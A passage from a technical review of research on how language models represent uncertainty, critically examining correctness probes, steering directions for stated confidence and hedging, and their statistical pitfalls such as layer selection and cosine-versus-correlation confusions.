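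Picking the best layer probably inflates the figures too. The paper describes a training set and a test set for each dataset, but no third set for choosing the layer. On a test set of 50 questions, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of 7 points, so the best of 32 layers can easily look better than chance. Some test sets may have been even smaller. On RoMQA, a dataset of questions with many answers, three models scored exactly 0.750 and others scored 0.667 and 0.583, as they might on a test set of a dozen questions. Cohen and colleagues give no error bars because, they argue, errors are probably negligible with so many models and datasets. That is reasonable for the overall average but not for comparisons between two models, and averaging doesn't remove the bias introduced by choosing the best layer.

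The results on which layers work best are more consistent. Probes did best when they read layers between about halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. In Mistral, the best was layer 17 of 32. Cacioli's probes on Gemma 3 4B, which read activations after the answer, also did best in a middle layer.

Model size made little difference. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters in the Llama family raised the probes' average score by just over one point. But each probe predicts the errors of its own model, so small models may not represent their limits as well as large ones do. A large model avoids many of the obvious errors, and the ones it still makes may be harder to predict.

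Cohen and colleagues conclude that further training significantly improves a model's representation of uncertainty. They compared base models with instruction-tuned models and with a Mistral model trained to use an "I don't know" token added to its vocabulary. But in the table above, only Llama improves on most datasets. Its instruction-tuned version does better than the base model on 11 of the 16, while tuned Qwen and tuned Mistral each do better on only seven.

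Their conclusion comes from a different calculation, which averages over the datasets at each layer and compares the resulting curves. The tuned models' curves peaked higher and several layers earlier. Both results can hold if tuning brings the best layers for different datasets closer together, because a single layer then works well for more of them. The vectors from instruction-tuned Llama also worked better on datasets they weren't trained on. Tuning may therefore have made the information more uniform across subjects without adding much to it.

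This is only indirectly relevant to amplification, because none of the three tuned models was trained specifically on stated percentages, and Cohen and colleagues trained new probes for each model instead of following one direction through training.

They also asked three of the pretrained models whether they knew the answer to each question. The accuracy of these self-assessments correlated with the accuracy of the probes at 0.38 to 0.45. If the correlation is across the 16 datasets, as their description suggests, it would have to be about 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level. Even a strong correlation would show only that probes and self-assessments do well on the same datasets, not that they use the same signal.

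### Several kinds of uncertainty, or one

Cohen and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets return very different vectors. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all pairs had a similarity close to 0. Most vectors also predicted correctness at close to chance on datasets other than their own. The main exceptions were between datasets on the same subject. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, vectors from each of three sets of maths problems also predicted correctness on the other two. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several largely independent representations of uncertainty, and suggest that this may contribute to hallucinations.

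The angles are weak evidence for this. Suppose two datasets share the same correctness direction, but each probe is trained on so few examples that it learns that direction plus a random noise vector three times as long. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, so the cosine similarity between the two probes would be about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, even though the underlying direction is the same. A useful comparison would be the angle between two probes trained on different halves of the same dataset, which the paper doesn't report.

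The failure to carry over to other datasets is better evidence, because a noisy vector would also be less accurate on its own dataset. But accuracy also depends on the constant b, which sets the probe's threshold. Suppose that in one dataset, right answers have a projection of 5 on some correctness direction and wrong answers have a projection of 0. A probe trained on that dataset will put its threshold at 2.5. If the projections in a second dataset are 9 and 4, the probe will call every answer right. If half of those answers are wrong, its accuracy will be 50%, the same as guessing, even though the direction separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

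Some of the apparently separate kinds of uncertainty could be one kind with a different threshold for each dataset. AUROC would reveal this because it ignores the threshold, but Cohen and colleagues used accuracy and precision. A shift in threshold probably affected P(IK) on arithmetic. When trained only on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194, which improved to 0.042 when arithmetic was added to the training.

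### A signal spread over many features

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report much better transfer between datasets. They worked with multiple-choice questions and three models of about 7 billion parameters, all tuned to follow instructions. For each option, they appended the option to the question, averaged the residual stream over the option's tokens, and had a small neural network predict the gap

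r = y − p

where p is the model's probability for the option and y is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it isn't. They then corrected the model's probabilities by the predicted gaps. If a model gives three options 50%, 30% and 20%, and the predicted gaps are −20, +30 and −10 points, the corrected probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%, and the second option becomes the answer.

After training on 10,000 commonsense and reading comprehension questions, the method raised accuracy over ordinary prompting with examples by 13 to 16 points on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, but by only 1 to 4 points on multiple-choice maths. Miao and colleagues' conference slides list a rise from 27.4% to 45.7% for Mistral on the maths questions, but ordinary prompting with examples already reached 44.9% in the paper.

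The method may transfer better partly because it subtracts the average predicted gap across each question's options. This cancels any shift that a new dataset causes equally in all the options, so the threshold problem doesn't arise. The probe also reads the activations after the candidate answer, while the probes of Cohen and colleagues had only the question.

Comparing options within a question also rules out question difficulty as the explanation, because a measure of difficulty can't favour one option over another. The probe must be using something about the options themselves. But that could be knowledge about the subject, which the probe learned to extract from the model's activations, rather than the model's confidence. The method also doesn't test whether the model uses the signal. It changes the output probabilities without adding anything to the activations, although Miao and colleagues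 call it steering.

Miao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to find out where the signal is. These networks approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which here had 4 to 16 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. They picked the 300 features that seemed most likely to matter and removed them one at a time. Removing a feature changed expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of only 0.0125 percentage points. Strengthening the helpful features together didn't help either. With the best 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and ECE rose by 0.14.

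Each attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from other positions, also contained little of the signal. A probe on a single head in DeepSeek-7B explained 2.2% of the variance in r on average, and 8.5% at best. Miao and colleagues ranked the model's 960 heads and added up their scores, and needed 526 heads to reach 80% of the total. But this sum treats the information in each head as separate, and the scores would look much the same if many heads carried copies of the same signal.

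The results don't rule out a correctness direction, because a direction can combine many features. Suppose the difference between right and wrong answers is spread equally over 100 features at right angles, and the correctness direction weights them all equally. Removing one feature would reduce the separation along the direction by only 1%, so a search for a single responsible feature would find nothing. A linear probe would still find the direction easily because it can combine all the features.

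In CORAL, linear probes did slightly better than neural networks with one to three hidden layers, so a single direction captured most of what the probes could extract. Miao and colleagues also tried to predict r from only the 100 directions along which the activations vary most. Performance kept improving as they added directions, which they took as a sign that the signal has many dimensions. But performance would also keep improving if the signal lay along a single direction at an angle to all of these. The test shows that the signal isn't concentrated where the activations vary most, but not how many dimensions it has.

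A correctness direction summarizes what a linear probe can extract from one layer on one set of questions. The network doesn't necessarily compute it as a single quantity or use it as one later on. Testing whether it does would require ablating the whole direction. Removing one feature at a time isn't enough, because if the information is spread out or duplicated, losing a single feature has little effect on the rest of the network.

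### Difficulty or self-knowledge

A probe that predicts a model's errors may just detect hard questions. Obscure names, long calculations and unusual topics make errors more likely in almost any language model, and a network can represent these features without representing anything about its own knowledge. This objection applies especially to the probes of Cohen and colleagues, which use only the question. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their P(IK) model might be learning how hard the question is in general.

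A probe that reads only the question also can't distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones when the model answers the same question several times. If a model samples ten answers and six are right, its activations at the end of the question are identical all ten times, so the best possible probe can only output 60% each time. Further tests are needed to show whether the probe's estimate follows this particular model's chance of success or the chance for models in general.

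Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different pretraining data. They trained a P(IK) classifier for each model and compared the classifiers on trivia questions that only one of the models got right.

| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

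Each classifier gives a higher average score to the questions its own model could answer. If both measured only general difficulty, they would score the same set higher. The gaps are small, at 5.5 and 6.8 points. Each classifier was also trained on its own model's results, so it may have learned which topics that model was good at, as an outside observer could.

Kadavath and colleagues removed this advantage in a second experiment by training both A and B to predict A's results and B's results. Both models had an AUROC of 0.863 on A's results. On B's results, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846. Part of that difference could arise because B is a better predictor overall. If each model has a fixed general skill and both gain the same amount from predicting themselves, that gain is half the sum of their leads on their own results, (0.000 + 0.026)/2, or about 0.013 in AUROC.

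*Generalized Correctness Models* reports a larger version of the crossed experiment, with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. It found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness, whether they were given the question alone or the question and the answer.

The main comparison uses accuracy, which is not very informative when the predictors are given only the question. Qwen answered 83.5% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would be about as accurate as the trained predictors, which scored 83.1% and 82.8%. An appendix gives AUROC.

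| Predictor | AUROC on Qwen's results | AUROC on Llama's results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, question only | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama, question only | 0.732 | 0.747 |
| Qwen, question and answer | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama, question and answer | 0.784 | 0.788 |

The same calculation gives a self-prediction bonus of 0.013 for predictions made from the question alone. For two pairs of smaller models in the same appendix, the bonus is 0.009 and 0.005. It is positive in every pair, including the one from 2022, but no larger than the noise between runs. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.719 in one run and 0.730 in another when predicting its own results.

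When the predictors also see the answer, the bonus falls to about −0.015 for the large models and one of the small pairs. A model that judges a wrong answer to be correct will tend to do so again when it checks, while a different model may catch the error. In another comparison, of five small models without any training, Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting the correctness of all five models' answers, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84. On their own answers, Mistral-7B reached only 0.63 and Gemma 3 4B 0.59.

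Other results in the paper support this. Qwen3-8B predicted its own results better after training on the results of eight models (0.867) than after training on its own alone (0.835). The researchers also trained versions that saw only the question and the chosen option, with or without the name of the model that had answered. AUROC was 0.852 with the name and 0.847 without it. Most of what the predictors learned therefore applies to language models in general.

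A model could still represent its own uncertainty and produce these results. Suppose two students have read the same textbooks. Each could predict the other's exam results from how sure she feels about each question. Neither would predict her own results any better, even though both would be relying on a real sense of what they know. Language models share much of their training data, and in these experiments they often got the same questions right. Llama could therefore be predicting Qwen's success from its own uncertainty, which would produce the results seen in the crossed comparison.

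This makes questions on which the models differ more informative. When Kadavath and colleagues restricted the crossed experiment to such questions, they found a similar pattern: B had an advantage in predicting its own results, but A did not. The predictors in both studies were also whole networks that the researchers had retrained or prompted to judge correctness, so the comparisons don't isolate the information in a model's activations as it answers. A sharper test would train linear probes on the unmodified activations of two models to predict the results of one of them, then compare the probes on questions that only one of the models gets right.

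The evidence so far indicates that pretrained models' activations predict whether their answers will be right, but most of this predictive power may come from what other models also know about the questions and answers. Even then, fine-tuning could connect this existing signal to stated confidence. The resulting model could be well calibrated even if its stated confidence mainly reflected how hard a question is.

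## The direction that controls how uncertain a model sounds

Researchers have found directions in the activations of several open models that control how sure the model sounds. Adding such a vector to the activations makes a model hedge, refuse or state a lower confidence percentage, and subtracting it makes the model sound surer. It is harder to establish how these directions relate to the ones that predict correctness, because much of the published evidence consists of angles between vectors, which can mislead.

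### Scoring doubt in words

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied verbal uncertainty, their term for the doubt that models express in ordinary sentences. They looked for a direction that controls it, following earlier work that traced refusals to a single direction. They define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener would assign to a claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore has higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth", whether or not Bournemouth is right.

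A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, read each answer and scored its decisiveness from 0 to 1. Verbal uncertainty is one minus this score, averaged over several sampled answers to the same question. The larger model's instructions include scored examples about an episode of a television series. An answer that starts with "I think" gets a decisiveness of 0.8, one that starts with "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" gets 0.6, and one that declines to name an episode gets 0.

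This scale treats a refusal as the extreme form of a hedge. In the judge's examples, even the heavily hedged answer has a verbal uncertainty of only 0.4, so a question can probably average 0.9 or more only if the model declines to answer it nearly every time. For their main application, Ji and colleagues built the vector from questions whose verbal uncertainty was at least 0.9 and questions where it was at most 0.05. The vector may therefore capture the difference between refusing and answering more than the difference between hedging and not hedging.

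### One vector from three sets of questions

Ji and colleagues worked with instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and with three sets of short factual questions called TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. They asked each model for a one-sentence answer that hedged if the model was unsure, and sorted the questions by verbal uncertainty. For each layer, they then computed a difference in means:

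r = mean of h over the most uncertain questions − mean of h over the most certain questions

Here h is the residual stream at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer, and r is scaled to length one.

From the middle layers onwards, the vectors that Ji and colleagues found for the three datasets had a high cosine similarity, whereas the correctness probes of Cohen and colleagues were nearly perpendicular for most pairs of datasets. Some of this difference is to be expected, because Ji and colleagues compared three kinds of factual question, while Cohen and colleagues compared maths, programming and common sense. The vectors are also averages over many questions, which are less noisy than the weights of a probe.

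The two groups contain different questions, so r may include anything that distinguishes questions a model declines from questions it answers without hedging, such as the obscurity of the names in them. Steering can show whether some part of r affects the output. Ji and colleagues added a multiple of r at every token, in every layer from the middle of the network to the end. Positive multiples raised verbal uncertainty and negative ones lowered it, in all three models and on all three datasets. A vector computed only from TriviaQA had the same effect on the other two datasets. Qwen responded less, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its larger activations, which a vector of length one changes proportionally less.

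In one example, increasing the steering strength made Llama hedge its answer before it stopped answering. Asked which river bounds Manhattan along with the Hudson and the East River, Llama correctly named the Harlem River without steering. With a small multiple of r, it said it was uncertain about the third river but still named the Harlem River. With ten times as much, it said it was unable to verify the river's name. The answer was correct at every strength at which the model gave one.

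This experiment could be circular because one language model, the judge, both selected the questions for r and scored the steered answers. The vector might have changed some other property of the text that affects the judge's scores. Ji and colleagues checked this on Llama and TriviaQA by building a second vector without the judge. They scored answers by their similarity to a list of phrases such as "I'm at a complete loss", using a separate model that turns text into vectors. Adding this second vector also raised the judge's scores.

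Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs verbal uncertainty. Their steering experiments show that one direction is enough to change it. But they found that direction by subtracting one average from another, which always gives one vector, however many separate mechanisms contribute to the difference. They also didn't ablate r, so they haven't shown that a model needs this direction to hedge.

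### Doubt in words and spread in meaning

A model that sounds sure may still give different answers when someone repeats the question. Semantic entropy measures this spread. To compute it, researchers sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and take the entropy of the group shares p:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Ji and colleagues list ten answers to the question of when McDonald's sold a million burgers. Three date the sale to 1954 or 1955, four decline to say, and each of the other three forms its own group. The shares are 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.42. With ten answers, semantic entropy ranges from 0, when all of them agree, to ln 10, or 2.30, when no two agree. The measure is similar to the answer consistency that Zhou and colleagues measured, and it also misses errors that a model repeats consistently. Llama consistently answered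 6 when asked what a third divided by a half is, so its semantic entropy was 0.

If the models' words reflected this spread, verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy should correlate strongly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The averages over the three datasets were 0.34 for this model, 0.28 for Mistral, 0.32 for Qwen and 0.60 for Llama-3.1-70B.

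Refusals probably explain part of the low correlation on PopQA. If a model refuses to answer a question all ten times, its verbal uncertainty is close to 1, but its semantic entropy is 0 because the refusals all mean the same thing. Llama did this for 31% of the questions on PopQA, compared with 3.2% on NQ-Open and 1.4% on TriviaQA. Ji and colleagues call this low entropy an artefact, since a refusal may correctly indicate that the model lacks the answer. The correlation therefore understates how well the model's words match its uncertainty, at least on PopQA.

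Many other answers were wrong, varied from sample to sample and contained no hedge. To correct these, Ji and colleagues steered along r with a strength that depended on the question:

α = normalised semantic entropy − verbal uncertainty

The method sets α to 0 when this difference is negative and caps it at a maximum chosen for each model, so it can make a model sound less sure but never surer. It was applied only to answers that a separate detector had flagged as likely errors. The table gives averages over the three datasets. Before steering, the models stated nearly all their wrong answers confidently.

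| Model | Confident errors | All errors after steering | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Confident errors became less common in every model, and the models lost few right answers. The table shows that much of this improvement came from refusals, although Ji and colleagues present the method as an alternative to abstaining because it can add a hedge and leave the answer in place. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points and errors of all kinds fell by 6.7, so about two thirds of the reduction came from questions the model stopped answering and the rest from wrong answers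 it now hedged. The split was similar in Mistral. In Qwen and the larger Llama, hedged errors made up more than half of the reduction.

Random vectors of comparable size also reduced confident errors in Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, the rate fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the direction r, so most of the improvement was not specific to r. The difference was much larger on NQ-Open, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with r. Random vectors barely changed the average verbal uncertainty of wrong answers, while r clearly raised it on all three datasets.

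Steering also raised the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy, from 0.34 to 0.55 on average in Llama-3.1-8B. But Ji and colleagues calculated the steering strength from the semantic entropy, so the increase is not evidence that the model itself connects the two.

### Accuracy and stated confidence in base models

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026), who also worked on CORAL, looked for representations of both internal and stated uncertainty in the same models. They studied three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and asked them to state their confidence as a percentage instead of hedging. With one prompt they asked the model only to solve a problem, and with another only to rate its chance of solving it.

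Miao and Ungar trained one linear probe on the solving prompt to predict the share of 50 attempts that the model got right, and another on the rating prompt to predict the confidence percentage the model stated. Both probes read the residual stream at the end of the prompt. On held-out questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in Qwen's accuracy, and the confidence probe up to 85% of the variance in its stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that it is overconfident because it fails to use the accuracy information it already has when it states its confidence.

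They also built steering vectors for stated confidence. To get a range of confidence levels for the same question, they used eleven versions of the rating prompt. They told the model to assume it was likely to be wrong in one version, told it to be cautious to varying degrees in several others, and added no instruction in another. For each question, they averaged the activations that preceded a stated confidence above 75% and subtracted the average of the activations that preceded one below 25%. They then averaged these differences over questions.

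Comparing activations within the same question avoids a problem with Ji and colleagues' vector, which is affected by differences between questions. Miao and Ungar write that this also controls for the framing of the prompt, but the two groups differ in their framing. Miao and Ungar's vector may therefore largely represent the instruction to be cautious. It would still be an expressed-uncertainty direction, but it could be a poor guide to what determines stated confidence when nobody has asked for caution.

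The table shows average stated confidence without steering and with steering in each direction. Steering strength is relative to the average length of an activation in the steered layer, so 0.75 means adding a vector three quarters as long as the average activation.

| Model and test | −0.75 | No steering | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, competition maths | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Mistral base, competition maths | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
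| Qwen base, competition maths | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |
| Llama base, maths vector on exam questions | 3.6% | 18.7% | 76.2% |
| Mistral base, maths vector on exam questions | 8.1% | 33.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen base, maths vector on exam questions | 58.3% | 64.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama instruction-tuned, vector from base | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral instruction-tuned, vector from base | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |
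| Qwen instruction-tuned, vector from base | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |

A vector computed only from maths problems changed stated confidence on exam questions in many subjects, on trivia, and on questions about common misconceptions. The effect was large in Llama and Mistral but small in Qwen. Puzzlingly, Llama's average unsteered confidence on the exam questions was 18.7% in this test but 48.5% in the one where Miao and Ungar used vectors from the same dataset, and they don't explain the difference.

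These vectors are very large, and Miao and Ungar report no comparison with random ones. Disruption probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because opposite vectors moved confidence in opposite directions. Smaller steps also changed confidence in the base models. At a strength of 0.25, Llama's confidence on maths rose from 45.3% to 55.1%, and at −0.25 it fell to 37.4%.

The instruction-tuned models are the most relevant to amplification. A direction found before instruction tuning still changed stated confidence afterwards, so the tuning did not have to create a way of expressing confidence from nothing. The effect was uneven at moderate strength. Subtracting the direction at a quarter of an activation's length lowered the tuned Llama's confidence only from 87.8% to 85.8%, while subtracting it at half the length lowered confidence to 39.2%. Miao and Ungar suggest that the underlying accuracy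 signal survives tuning and that tuned models are overconfident because they fail to read it out. But the vector they transferred controls what the model states, so its survival is not evidence that the accuracy signal also survives.

Finally, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem, and steered its stated confidence to match. On competition maths, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. As with Ji and colleagues' method, the researchers supplied the connection between the internal estimate and the stated confidence. The steered model's stated confidence is approximately the probe's estimate, so someone could get the same calibration by printing that estimate. The result does confirm that accuracy information was available in the activations and that stated confidence could be changed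 independently of it.

### What a right angle means

The accuracy signal and the confidence signal can be correlated even if the cosine similarity between their directions is close to 0. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions, while the correlation also depends on how the activations are distributed.

Let u and v be two directions and h an activation. The signals are the projections u·h and v·h. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together, the correlation between the signals is

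correlation = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This correlation equals the cosine similarity if the activations vary equally in all directions, since Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. Otherwise the two can be very different. For example, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the covariance between them is 0.8, then uᵀΣv is 0.8, both terms under the square root are 1, and the correlation is 0.8.

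Suppose a model answers twenty questions, and each question is represented by two coordinates. The first is +1 if the model's answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The second is +1 if the model states high confidence and −1 if it states low confidence.

- nine right answers with high confidence: (1, 1)
- nine wrong answers with low confidence: (−1, −1)
- one right answer with low confidence: (1, −1)
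- one wrong answer with high confidence: (−1, 1)

The variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, as before. The stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.90, even though the correctness and confidence directions are exactly perpendicular.

Signals along two similar directions can also be uncorrelated. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but the signals along them are uncorrelated if the coordinates each have variance 1 and their covariance is −0.75.

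We might even expect perpendicular directions in a network that uses its correctness signal well. Suppose one layer writes the signal along u, and a later layer reads it and writes a confidence along v. If u and v are perpendicular, other parts of the network can read either one without interference from the other. The stated confidence would then come entirely from the correctness signal, even though the cosine between u and v would be 0. Changing the activation along u before the later layer would reveal the connection, because the projection on v would change too. Miao and Ungar don't report this test.

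If u and v are perpendicular, steering along v can change stated confidence without changing an accuracy probe's output in the same layer. This is because adding αv to an activation changes its projection on u by α(u·v), which is 0 when the directions are perpendicular. This is convenient for the paper's calibration method.

Noise in the weights could also hide a shared direction, as with Cohen and colleagues' probes. Miao and Ungar acknowledge that comparing a single pair of weight vectors can miss shared structure, and they report four further analyses in an appendix. For these, they found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. The table compares their results with what the same analyses would give in the example with a correlation of 0.8.

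| Analysis | Result | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average angle between the two sets of directions | 76.0° to 79.6° | 90° |
| Confidence probe's R² kept after removing the accuracy directions | 96% to 99% | 100% |
| Largest correlation between combinations of the directions | at most 0.40 | 0.80 |
| R² when one set of directions predicts the other quantity | at most 0.056 | 0.64 |

Neither the angles nor the removal test can rule out the objection, because both would make strongly correlated signals look separate. In the example, deleting the first coordinate doesn't change the second, so stated confidence stays perfectly predictable. Miao and Ungar call the removal test their strongest functional evidence, but they removed the directions only from recorded activations. The test therefore measures what a probe can recover, not what the model would have stated without those directions.

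The remaining two analyses do answer the objection, because they account for how the activations are distributed. Correlations were at most 0.40 and mostly between 0.23 and 0.36, and the accuracy directions predicted little of the stated confidence. So the two signals were only weakly related in these data, though not independent. Miao and Ungar's conclusion is probably right about their models, but the support for it comes from these two analyses rather than from the right angle.

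Two features of the data could have made the relation look weaker than it is. In these analyses, the accuracy directions explained no more than about a third of the variance in accuracy, so they missed much of the signal that the original probe had found. And if the activations came from all eleven versions of the rating prompt, the instructions would have changed stated confidence for reasons unrelated to the question. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 under a single prompt and the instructions quadruple the variance in confidence, the correlation falls to 0.8/√4, or 0.4.

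A simpler measurement, which doesn't involve the geometry, would be the correlation or AUROC between stated confidence and accuracy under the plain rating prompt. It would show directly how much information reaches the output. Miao and Ungar report calibration errors, which can be large even when confidence ranks the questions perfectly, as with Model C.

### Rating a problem before solving it

Miao and Ungar also compared the directions by a second method, which gave a different result for the same model. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations at low stated confidence from those at high stated confidence, and did the same for accuracy. With the rating prompt, the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors was near 0 in early layers and reached +0.26 in layer 21 of Qwen. With a joint prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, it was negative in all layers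 and reached −0.63 in layer 15.

The +0.26 is compatible with the value below 0.04 for the probes, because differences in means include correlations between activations that probe weights remove. The weights w of an ordinary linear regression satisfy Σw = c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c is the covariance between the activations and the quantity being predicted. For a quantity with two values, such as right and wrong, the difference in means is proportional to c, and therefore to Σw. In the example with a covariance of 0.8, the probe weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but the corresponding differences in means, along (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), have a cosine of 0.98. The prompts also differ, since both differences in means came from the same prompt and the two probes did not.

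Miao and Ungar call the change from +0.26 to −0.63 the reasoning contamination effect. In their account, working on a problem disrupts the model's assessment of its confidence, perhaps because the network treats signs of effort as signs of engagement and becomes more confident about the hardest problems.

The wording of the joint prompt makes this explanation doubtful, because it tells the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem. Miao and Ungar also state that they took all activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written a rating or any working, so whatever reversed the sign was present before any written reasoning. The prompts also end differently. The rating prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the next token should be a number, while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the final answer. Activations at the last token of a prompt are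 largely used to predict the next token, so the two sets of activations may not be comparable.

Miao and Ungar also found that steering stated confidence while the model was solving the problem reduced its accuracy. The two tasks may interfere with each other, but adding a vector whose length is a large fraction of the activation's could also damage the solution by itself. To test whether reasoning contaminates confidence, they would need activations taken after the solution, along with a rating the model gives at the same point.

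### Directions built from words of doubt

A third approach builds directions from words such as "ambiguous", "unknown" and "doubtful", without training on right and wrong answers or asking any model for its confidence. In *U-Space* (October 2026), Braun, Loose and colleagues did this with the Jacobian lens, a method Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier that year.

The lens estimates how a change in a middle layer affects the words a model is disposed to produce. Let J be the average derivative of the final layer's activations, at the current and later positions, with respect to an activation in the middle layer. Adding a small vector δ in the middle layer then changes the final activations by about Jδ. If a word's score in the final layer is its projection on a vector w, the score changes by

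w·(Jδ) = (Jᵀw)·δ

So Jᵀw is the direction in the middle layer that raises the word's score most for a given size of change, on average over many ordinary texts. Every word that the model treats as a single token has such a direction.

Braun and colleagues took 61 words expressing doubt and 348 expressing certainty from published lists. They sorted both sets into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they averaged the directions of the doubt words and subtracted the average for the certainty words. They then adjusted the four resulting vectors to be at right angles.

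To predict errors, they read the residual stream two thirds of the way through the network, at the token that ends the model's written reasoning. They combined the four projections into a single doubt score and multiplied it by the average entropy of the token probabilities during the reasoning. They tested three reasoning models on exam questions, olympiad maths and trivia. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, so they also calculated AUROC among responses of similar length, as shown in the table.

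| Method | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of response | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Average token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Doubt directions | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Doubt directions × token entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |
| Linear probe, trained on the same test | 0.771 | 0.756 | 0.720 |
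| Linear probe, trained on a different test | 0.591 | 0.616 | 0.635 |

The doubt directions predict errors about as well as semantic entropy, with almost no extra computation. They do worse than a probe trained on labelled answers from the same test, so they capture only part of the available information. But they do better than a probe trained on a different test, though the probe figures come from a single run and the other figures are averages over three.

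These directions raise the probability of words of doubt and also carry information about whether the answer is right, a closer connection than the near-zero cosine in Miao and Ungar's study would suggest. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Braun and colleagues studied larger models, trained to reason at length, and read the activations after the reasoning, while Miao and Ungar read theirs before it. A model has more information about whether it can answer correctly after trying to solve a problem than after only reading it.

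The score captures more than the number of hedges in the reasoning. Counting words of doubt gave an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.59 among responses of similar length. In Gemma, 77% of the responses had none of these words in the reasoning, and the combined score had an AUROC of 0.686 on them, about the same as on all responses. Braun and colleagues also used the lens to list the 15 words that each model was most disposed to produce at the end of its reasoning, and at most 0.1% of the lists contained a word of doubt. The activations did contain a signal for words of doubt, but it was much weaker than the signals for other words. As with the probes in earlier studies, this signal could reflect the difficulty of the question as well as the model's own uncertainty.

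Braun and colleagues also steered Qwen3.5 along each of the four directions. Adding them to the activations of simple questions made the model hesitate. Adding the ambiguity direction during part of the reasoning made the model less confident in that part. The vectors were 3% to 17% as long as the activations, much shorter than Miao and Ungar's, so disruption is less of a concern, although Braun and colleagues added them in 23 layers. But they present individual examples and don't measure how often the effect occurs or compare it with the effect of random directions. It is also unclear whether the four directions reliably produce different kinds of doubt.

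### One direction or several

Braun and colleagues have four directions because they chose four categories, and they made the directions perpendicular. Neither property is a finding about the models, so neither contradicts Ji and colleagues' claim that there is only one direction.

In a more informative experiment, they wrote twelve pairs of prompts for each category, without using any of the words they were looking for. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. The question in one prompt is how many crates there were when "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, and the other prompt has "the morning van" in place of "it". The difference between the average activations for the ambiguous and unambiguous prompts gives a direction for ambiguity. In Qwen3.5, the lens translated this direction into words including "ambiguous" and "uncertain". The directions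 for the other categories produced "controversial" for conflicting evidence, "cannot" and "unable to" for incompleteness, and "dubious" for general uncertainty.

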